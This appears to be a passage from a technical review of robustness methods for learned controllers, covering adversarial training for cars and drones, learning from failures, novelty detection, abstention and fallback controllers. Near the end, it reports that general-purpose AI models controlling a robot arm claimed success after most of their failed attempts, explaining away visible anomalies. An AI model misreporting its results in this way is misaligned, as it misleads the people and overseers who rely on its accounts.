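Between updates of the driving agent, ADV-0's attacker learns to propose more damaging paths, with a penalty for straying too far from normal traffic. The setting τ controls how strongly ADV-0 favours damaging paths. If τ is 0.1 and one path would reduce the agent's reward by 0.2 more than another, ADV-0 picks it about 7.4 times as often. The agent learned less when the attacker always chose the worst path, probably because those paths were too hard to cope with early in training. Setting τ to 5 made the choice close to random and also worked less well than 0.1.

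The researchers tested the agents against attackers from other methods. The table gives the percentage of drives that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each. CAT is an earlier adversarial method that looks for likely collisions.

| Test | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 18.3 | 15.9 |
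| ADV-0 attacker | 37.4 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| CAT attacker | 36.8 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| SAGE attacker | 33.9 | 30.7 | 26.3 |
| Heuristic attacker | 31.0 | 26.1 | 21.7 |

ADV-0's agents crashed 22 to 30% less often than agents trained on recorded traffic when they faced the three attackers they hadn't trained with. They also crashed 24% less often in recorded traffic with no attacker. This suggests that the training made them better drivers in general, whereas nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play.

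The unfamiliar attackers were fairly similar to the familiar one. Each sends another car along a troublesome path in the same kind of scene, but they choose the path differently. A better test used real recordings of rare situations, such as moments when two vehicles were within 0.4 seconds of a collision. When the surrounding traffic could react, agents trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for agents trained on recorded traffic. No attacker designed these situations, so the training also helped with natural rare events. But the recordings show ordinary kinds of road user doing unusual things, so they give little idea of how the agents would handle a flooded road.

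*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also proves a lower limit on the agent's reward in real traffic. It equals the reward under attack minus a penalty of

√2 · γ/(1 − γ) · V · √D.

V is the maximum value the agent can expect from any state, D measures how far the attacker has moved from normal traffic, and γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this step's. With a typical γ of 0.99, the penalty is about 140 × V × √D. This is more than V unless D is below about 0.00005, when the attacker has hardly changed. The theorem also assumes that real traffic stays close to the normal traffic the attacker learned from. The crash rates are therefore much better evidence for the method than the guarantee.

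### Drones under unfamiliar attacks

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger change, from attacks on one sensor of a simulated four-rotor drone to attacks on another. The attacks gave the drone false readings. The GPS position drifted by up to 20 metres, and the gyroscope reading swung back and forth by up to 90 degrees.

ARMOR is an alternative to adversarial training that does not use a learning opponent. During training, a "teacher" network receives the drone's sensor readings and the details of the attack, such as which sensor is wrong and by how much. It compresses them into a summary, and the controller learns to fly from that summary. A "student" network then learns to produce the same summary from only the last 200 time steps of readings, since a real drone would not have the details of the attack.

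When training covered the attacks used in the test, ARMOR succeeded in 83 to 94% of missions, depending on the sensor, and a controller trained with RARL succeeded in 78 to 92%. Neither controller crashed. The next table shows results for each controller when it had trained on attacks against only one sensor.

| Attack in training | Attack in test | RARL successes (%) | RARL crashes (%) | ARMOR successes (%) | ARMOR crashes (%) |
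|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0 | 75 | 50 | 10 |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5 | 70 | 70 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5 | 80 | 55 | 8 |

Almost nothing the RARL controller learned carried over to another sensor. ARMOR did much better, perhaps because a drone's readings over time have to be consistent with each other, and a false reading breaks that consistency whether it drifts or swings. ARMOR's memory of recent readings could explain some of its lead, so the test doesn't separate the teacher's effect from the memory's.

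An attacker can also overwrite the controller's commands before they reach the motors, without tampering with the sensors. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) retrained ARMOR for such attacks and found that it completed 23 to 85% of missions, depending on which command the attack altered. When the attack altered all four commands, every flight crashed. Their own system, ASGARD, adds a small network called a monitor, which sits between the controller and the motors and learns to replace corrupted commands. It completed 94 to 97% of missions when the attack altered one command, and 67% when it altered all four.

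Salehi and Pattabiraman then trained both systems on attacks against one of the drone's four commands and tested them on attacks against the other three. The pitch command moves the drone forwards, roll moves it sideways, thrust moves it up or down, and gain scales its overall speed.

| Attack in training | Attack in test | ARMOR successes (%) | ARMOR crashes (%) | ASGARD successes (%) | ASGARD crashes (%) |
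|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 18 | 81 | 80 | 12 |
| Pitch | Thrust | 50 | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Pitch | Gain | 80 | 15 | 91 | 5 |
| Gain | Pitch | 16 | 82 | 44 | 10 |
| Gain | Roll | 14 | 86 | 81 | 18 |
| Gain | Thrust | 64 | 4 | 96 | 0 |

ASGARD's success rate on unfamiliar commands ranged from 44 to 96%, so a single average would hide wide variation. These attacks are also closer to the training attacks than a switch from GPS to gyroscope is, because each adds an error to one of the same four numbers.

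All these flights took place in one simulator with one model of drone, and one university laboratory developed both systems. The attacks followed preset patterns, and nobody trained an opponent to find the patterns that ARMOR or ASGARD handled worst. An attacker might also avoid the new defence, for example by changing commands after the monitor has approved them. Salehi and Pattabiraman say only that their design shortens the time available for tampering, not that it eliminates it. They did not test ASGARD against sensor attacks, so it is unknown whether it keeps ARMOR's protection against them.

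### Opponent pools and forgetting

Training against only the latest opponent, as in simple self-play, can make a player cycle through strategies without becoming harder to exploit. Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors always plays rock. Its opponent learns to play paper, so the player switches to scissors, the opponent to rock, and the player to paper. Each switch beats the opponent's current move but loses to its next one. If the player instead trains against a pool that contains rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, every move does equally well on average, so it gains nothing by switching.

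The drone-interception study found that pursuers trained against a pool of past evaders did much better than those trained against only the latest one. However, systems trained without a deliberate pool do not always forget earlier opponents. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, each new KataGo network could still beat all the earlier adversaries. Its training sample was large enough to include games from every earlier round, which in effect gave it a pool. The adversaries could also beat every earlier KataGo network, although their own training sample no longer included their old games. Their tactics evidently still worked against the earlier networks.

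The defended KataGo therefore kept its defences against nine adversaries but lost to a tenth. Training against a pool of opponents prevents forgetting, but it protects against new tactics only if the opponents are varied enough or the system generalises from them.

In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of simulated fighter aircraft against a pool of up to 50 opponents. They rated each opponent by how often it beat one scripted pilot, and mostly chose opponents whose rating was close to a target that rose as the aircraft improved. When the pool was full, they tended to discard opponents much weaker or stronger than the current aircraft.

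Li and colleagues trained one version against a fixed opponent and attribute its high win rate during training to overfitting. This is plausible, since the opponent never got harder, but they didn't test that version against new opponents. The full method beat several other learning algorithms, but those had trained against the same pool of opponents, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of the pool.

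Their way of choosing opponents might also discard the most useful ones. The adversary that beat KataGo plays at about a beginner's level against anyone else, so if it were rated by its results against an ordinary opponent, it would look far too weak to keep. To expose blind spots, a pool would have to rate opponents by how well they do against the player in training.

Training against varied opponents may still miss weaknesses that appear only in certain environments. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that therefore chooses the opponent and the environment together.

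### Higher costs or a moved weakness

Adversarial training may make a system harder to attack, or it may only move the weak point. For KataGo, the answer depends on how much it searches. With 256 visits per move, the network from the nine rounds lost over 60% of its games to a new adversary that had trained for only 500 processor-days. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo, so at this level of search the defence hadn't increased the training an attacker needed. With 4,096 visits, the new adversary's win rate levelled off at 4%, while the original had won 97% against the undefended network. The ninth-round adversary still won often at that level, but it had trained against every version of the defence.

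Search therefore made a weak defence fairly good against an attacker who started late. A drone that must react within a fraction of a second can't search for long, so it may have only the weaker defence.

A weakness that training has moved elsewhere is also a smaller problem when no opponent is looking for it. If training makes a car safer around aggressive drivers but leaves it helpless in some one-in-a-million situation, ordinary traffic will rarely produce that situation, so the reduction in near misses on real recordings is a real gain. An enemy, however, would look for the remaining weakness, and could use a captured drone to practise against a copy of the system.

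If a defence shifts an agent's weakness to different attacks, tests can easily miss it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defended agents and attacked each using one method with 432 different combinations of settings. The combinations that did the most damage to one agent often failed against the others. Some earlier studies tried as few as 30. If 5% of combinations can beat a defence, a random sample of 30 will miss all of them about one time in five, and the agent will look robust.

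## Trials of failure data, novelty detection and fallback controllers

Adversarial training creates new failures to learn from, but robots also fail in ordinary use, and developers usually discard the recordings of those failures. Successful demonstrations rarely include a missed grasp or a dropped object, so a controller trained only to copy them learns little about what to do when a movement goes wrong. Other remedies are designed on the assumption that training will never cover everything. They are meant to recognise an unfamiliar situation, adjust to it, or hand control to a simpler controller.

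### Learning from failures

In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) tested two uses of failures on π0.5, one of the robot models that did badly on LIBERO-PRO. They trained it on 1,500 successful simulated demonstrations, then let it attempt its tasks and recorded its failures. They used a motion planner, which calculates a path for the arm, to turn failed attempts into successful ones, and added 1,000 of these corrected recordings to the training data.

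The second use needs no corrections. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. Zheng and colleagues added a second generator, which learned from 1,500 failures to produce the kind of movement that fails. At each step both generators propose a direction, and the robot's movement follows

success direction − λ × failure direction, with λ = 1 − cos φ,

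where φ is the angle between the two proposals. When they point the same way, λ is 0 and the failure generator has no influence. This suits the start of a reach, when good and bad attempts look alike. When they are at right angles, λ is 1. The full method, adaptive failure-informed learning (AFIL), combines both uses.

The table gives success rates on three unfamiliar tasks, with 75 trials for each figure.

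| Unfamiliar task | Successes only (%) | With corrected failures (%) | Full AFIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing a new cylinder upright | 14.7 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Stacking cubes among clutter | 16.0 | 41.3 | 48.0 |
| Sorting new kinds of fruit | 10.7 | 54.7 | 64.0 |

Most of the gain came from the corrected failures. They also gave the model two-thirds more successful recordings, so part of the gain may come from simply having more of them. The tasks weren't entirely new either, since the model had already practised standing a peg upright and stacking cubes without clutter.

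Steering away from failures helped even without corrections. On a familiar task with a bowl, a plate and a spoon, it raised success from 38.6% to 50.7%. On a real arm picking up a cube, the same trained network succeeded in 25 of 50 trials with steering off and 46 of 50 with it on.

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also made π0.5 worse by training it on failures. Their benchmark has 40 simulated tasks, each with a hidden trap, such as a transparent lid over a box or a key that turns the unusual way. They trained two robot models on successful recordings, then trained them again with failed recordings added. In the second round, the instruction for each recording ended with a label for success or failure, and in the test the researchers always asked for success.

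Each model had up to three attempts at each of 31 versions of the tasks that it hadn't trained on. With failures added to the training data, π0.5 solved 3 versions instead of 5 after a shorter training run, and 2 instead of 7 after a longer one. DM0.5-MEM solved 1 instead of 6. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all three comparisons also showed a drop on the versions used in training.

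Xie and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but the two studies differ in several ways that could matter. A corrected failure includes a movement that works from the bad position, while a labelled failure contains only the mistake. AFIL also kept its uncorrected failures in a separate generator, whereas LEAF trained a single network to produce both good and bad movements, distinguished only by a few words in the instruction. Fei and colleagues had found that instructions had little effect on a similar model in some tasks, so the label may have had little effect too. The total amount of training was also fixed, so training on failed recordings left less for successful ones.

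A recording of a near miss on the road resembles a corrected failure because it contains both the danger and a manoeuvre that avoided it. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* reports that training a vehicle's software on near misses as well as crashes improved its safety performance by 90% at the university's test track. The announcement doesn't define safety performance or give the number of tests, so the 90% figure is hard to interpret.

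Including near misses helps because they occur about a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated tests. If one moment in a million leads to a crash, including near misses raises the share of useful examples to about one in a thousand and reduces the penalty in Liu and Feng's theorem from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand. Henry Liu, who directs the test facility, also describes a "seesaw problem", in which training that fixes one fault later turns out to have left or created another. KataGo's developers had a similar experience with each new defence.

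### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

An archive of past failures cannot include kinds of failure that have not happened yet, but a system might still protect itself if it could detect that a situation is unfamiliar.

A novelty detector gives each input a score that should rise as the input becomes less like the training data. One common score is the distance to the nearest training examples, measured in a network's internal features. Another is the amount of disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. A third is based on a model's estimate of how probable the input is under the training distribution.

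To set a threshold, developers score familiar inputs that they kept out of training. Suppose they have 99 such inputs and want to accept at least 95% of familiar cases. They use the 95th smallest score as the threshold. If future familiar inputs come from the same source, the chance that a new one exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. The calculation uses no unfamiliar inputs, so it does not show how many of those the detector will catch.

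Detection can still work well. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, built a detector for simulated robots that learned to walk or run from camera images. With its threshold set to flag 5% of familiar inputs, the detector flagged more than 95% of inputs when the robot's torso became several times heavier, including at weights not used to set up the detector.

But as with malware detectors, most alarms would be false if novel inputs were rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel. Among 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 95 of the 100 novel ones and 4,995 of the familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% while the detector still caught as many novel inputs, and raising the threshold usually makes it miss more of them.

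Waiting for several alarms in a row helps when a change lasts. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 sets of three familiar inputs, and the detector would still catch 86% of lasting changes. But neighbouring inputs resemble each other, so false alarms tend to come in runs. Waiting also suits a heavier torso, which stays heavy, better than a vehicle that cuts in front of a car, which may be visible for only a second.

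### Predictions that look familiar and are wrong

Many controllers choose an action by predicting its result, and a novelty detector can check whether the predicted result looks familiar. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this check can miss a dangerous action because the prediction is wrong.

The researchers trained a model only on collision-free simulated drives around an obstacle. Steering varied little near the obstacle in these recordings, since most other commands would have caused a crash. The model therefore learned that steering made little difference there. It predicted nearly the same result for safe and unsafe turns, one that resembled the safe drives in its training data. As they moved the steering further from the recorded commands, the model's error grew, but the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the alarm threshold.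 In some cases the disagreement between networks even fell, because they made the same mistake.

Yu and colleagues prove when a novelty score must miss a large prediction error. Suppose each unit of extra steering changes the true result by at least 1 but the predicted result by at most 0.1. If the prediction was exact for the recorded command, its error after d units is at least 0.9d. Suppose also that the novelty score starts 0.5 below the threshold and rises by at most 1 for each unit of change in the prediction. The score can't cross the threshold until d exceeds 5, and by then the error is at least 4.5. A better threshold wouldn't solve this, because the score depends on a prediction that barely changes with steering.

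Their remedy penalizes the model during training when its predictions respond too weakly to the controls in situations the data covers well. They tested it on a real robot that received random driving commands. A filter replaced any command whose predicted result looked unfamiliar. The table shows how often the robot avoided the obstacles in 50 trials.

| Novelty score | Original model (%) | Model with the penalty (%) |
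|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest examples | 24 | 38 |
| Disagreement between networks | 15 | 75 |
| Estimated probability | 90 | 100 |

The choice of score mattered at least as much as the remedy. The filter that used disagreement also planned further ahead than the other two, so the rows differ in more than the score.

### Refusing to answer

A classifier can abstain when it is uncertain. Whether it should depends on how harmful a wrong label is compared with an abstention. If a wrong label is five times as harmful, the classifier should give a label only when its chance of error is below 20%.

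This rule needs an accurate estimate of that chance. The Air Force's overconfident target recogniser would have answered under this rule. At its actual accuracy of about 25%, the average loss from each answer would have been 3.75 times the loss from a refusal. A novelty score can provide a separate reason to refuse, but only if it rises in the conditions where the classifier fails.

Refusal can also make a system safe but nearly useless when data are sparse. In the 40-engagement example used to illustrate the Good-Turing estimate, a system that answered only for types of engagement in its record would refuse about three-quarters of the time.

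There is a similar trade-off when a filter overrides a robot's movements. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold. Each row covers 1,000 trials.

| Familiar inputs the threshold should accept (%) | Failed trials (%) | Safe but unfinished trials (%) |
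|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.6 | 15.7 |
| 90 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 95 | 8.5 | 0.7 |

Tightening the threshold from 95% to 90% nearly halved the failures. Tightening it further to 80% tripled the number of unfinished trials and prevented almost no more failures, perhaps because those that remained came from movements that looked familiar.

When a system refuses to act, someone else also has to handle the problem. Staffing estimates based on ordinary days will be too low if many machines encounter unfamiliar conditions at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut.

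### Adjusting during use

Once a system has detected a change, it could try to adapt, but in Zhao's experiments this was much harder than detection. When the walking robot's torso became three or five times heavier, its average score fell to about 26. Retraining the whole controller on the new condition reduced the robot's score in normal conditions by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. Using a single correction network for all conditions reduced the normal score by 410 points.

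Zhao's best method left the original controller unchanged and added a small network for each known change. The detector selected the network that would adjust the controller's action. This raised the walker's score with a heavier torso by 5 to 8 points without a clear loss in normal conditions. The gain is statistically solid but tiny compared with the walker's score of about 935 in a supplementary test with altered friction, which hardly affected it.

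A novelty score shows that something has changed, but not which joint should move differently or by how much. It also did not identify which change had occurred. Zhao tried eight ways of telling familiar changes in torso weight from new ones, and all did little better than guessing. The method also failed when weaker motors made the robot's results erratic. The correction network learned by comparing better and worse attempts, but in this case the differences were mostly due to luck. The network lowered the average score from 65 to about 48, though that drop could be due to chance.

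Adaptation has worked better where part of the system still responded correctly. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a group of networks to control a simulated four-legged robot, giving each network a different random selection of the sensor readings. The robot acted on a consensus that gave more weight to confident networks. The system had no separate detector, and each network adjusted itself towards the consensus after every step.

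When Lemmel and colleagues added a constant error to one joint sensor, the robot stopped walking. Groups whose networks each received about 50% or 70% of the readings recovered most of their performance, but slowly, over 100 practice episodes. Groups whose networks received every reading never recovered, and neither did any group with learning switched off. Networks that don't receive the faulty sensor's readings are unaffected, so the others can learn from them. A slippery floor or an opponent's new tactic would affect every network, and the researchers haven't tested faults in several sensors at once.

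General-purpose AI models can adapt faster by reasoning about what went wrong. In the main LEAF experiment, such models controlled the robot arm through software tools. On tasks that reset between attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts 86% of the time, but 62% of the time when a fresh copy with no memory made each new attempt. Both conditions allowed three attempts, so the 24-point difference came from experience with the earlier failures.

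These models still had trouble working out causes. On two tasks where failure was hard to see, the models tested claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts. In most of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model had noticed something odd and explained it away. In one case the arm stopped too high above a box, with the block it held resting on the transparent lid, but Opus decided that the block had reached the bottom. Telling Opus the hidden cause raised its recovery rate on the hardest traps from 43% to 93%, so it could usually carry out the solution once it knew the cause.

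A short set of rules also helped another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol. Xie and colleagues told it, for example, to test an assumption with a small reversible movement and to change a decisive choice after each failure. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, but its first-attempt rate rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%, which could be chance. Most of the measured benefit therefore depended on being able to retry the same problem, which may not be possible in a crash or a battle.

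### Pairing a learned controller with a conventional one

Conventional methods have sometimes done better than learned ones. A fixed rule did so for an online service on some workloads, and physics-based models did so for record winds. Designers can therefore run a conventional controller alongside a learned one, but how well this protects the system depends on how they combine the two.

Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, tested one combination on a real drone. Air from the rotors disturbs a drone as it lands, and a small network learned to predict this disturbance from landings on flat ground. A conventional program called an observer compared the drone's actual motion with the motion that a physics model predicted, and estimated whatever the network had missed. The controller then cancelled

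total disturbance = network's prediction + observer's correction.

If the true upward push is 2 newtons and the network predicts 3, the observer's estimate should settle near −1 newton. The network provides a fast first estimate, and the observer corrects its error after a short delay, however large the error is.

The researchers then placed a slope near the landing area, which changed the airflow. The table gives the average height error after the drone had settled, over five landings per condition. All three versions used the same basic controller.

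| Added to the basic controller | Flat ground (cm) | Near the slope (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Network only | 2.49 | 3.74 |
| Observer only | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.37 | 1.53 |

The pairing remained stable near the slope and had less than half the error of the network alone, but the observer alone did best. With only five landings, chance could have affected the results considerably, and it probably explains why the observer alone had a lower error near the slope than on flat ground. The ranking still makes sense, because near the slope the paired observer had to correct the network's mistakes as well as the disturbance.

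Limiting how sharply the network's output could change reduced this problem. With half the original limit, the pairing's error was 0.71 cm on flat ground and 0.63 cm near the slope. A designer would have to choose that limit before knowing what the drone will meet, and the original limit looked better on flat ground. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the error stays bounded if the limit is low enough and the disturbance doesn't change too quickly, but a bounded error can still be large.

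In fast flight close to the ground, the network and observer together had an error of 4.09 cm, about the same as the basic controller, while the observer alone had an error of 1.91 cm. The combination still kept the drone flying, so the researchers could collect 30 seconds of data and retrain the network, which reduced the error to 0.89 cm. Adaptation succeeded here because the observer's estimates provided the values the network should have predicted, which Zhao's novelty detector couldn't do.

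Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, combined two controllers in a way that gave much less protection. In a simulated car, a learned controller and a conventional one each chose a steering angle, and the car used a fixed blend:

steering = 0.92 × learned command + 0.08 × conventional command.

The conventional part was model predictive control, which uses a physics model to plan the next 15 commands and applies the first. Tatari ran each controller 125 times from a range of starting positions. The learned controller usually followed the path more closely, but left it completely in three runs. The blend failed in the same three, while model predictive control and a simpler conventional controller did not fail in any run.

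All three failures began at the edge of the training range, with the car 40 cm off its path and pointing about 6 degrees away from it. The learned controller turned the wheels the wrong way by 23 degrees, the maximum in this simulation. Even if the conventional controller had commanded 23 degrees the other way, the blend would still have steered more than 19 degrees in the wrong direction. The conventional controller would need at least half the weight in the blend to cancel such a mistake.

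Tatari had chosen the weights by testing on one ordinary run, where the score improved as the learned controller's share grew. Tuning this way tends to remove the protection, because a fallback contributes little when nothing goes wrong. The drone's observer had no fixed share, so its correction could grow with the network's error.

Tatari suggests giving the conventional controller more weight when sensors or other vehicles report unusual conditions, which would again depend on detecting them in time. Tatari also describes, but didn't test, a safety filter that checks the learned command against a physics model and changes it if the car could no longer stay within safe limits. The filter's protection would depend on the physics model still being right, for instance about tyre grip.

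### When a safe fallback exists

A car can often stop, which makes it easier to protect than many other machines, but its monitor still has to detect the problem early enough. A car that needs 32 metres to brake from 80 km/h travels another 22 metres if the monitor takes a second to raise an alarm. It will not stop in time if that second begins 40 metres from a flooded stretch of road. Stopping on a motorway or a railway crossing can also create a new danger.

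Some systems have a fallback other than stopping. If a sepsis model gives no score, doctors can still examine the patient as they did before the model existed. A forecaster who distrusts a learned forecast can use a numerical one. An analyst can check a doubtful vehicle in a satellite image if nobody needs the answer within seconds.

Other situations have no neutral action. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an interceptor that breaks off its pursuit lets the target through. If an air-defence system can't tell whether an approaching object is a missile or an airliner, either firing or holding fire could kill people. A conventional controller may keep the aircraft level, but it can't identify the target.

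An opponent can also exploit the fallback. If an uncrewed supply truck stops whenever it detects something unfamiliar, a cardboard box in the road may stop a convoy.
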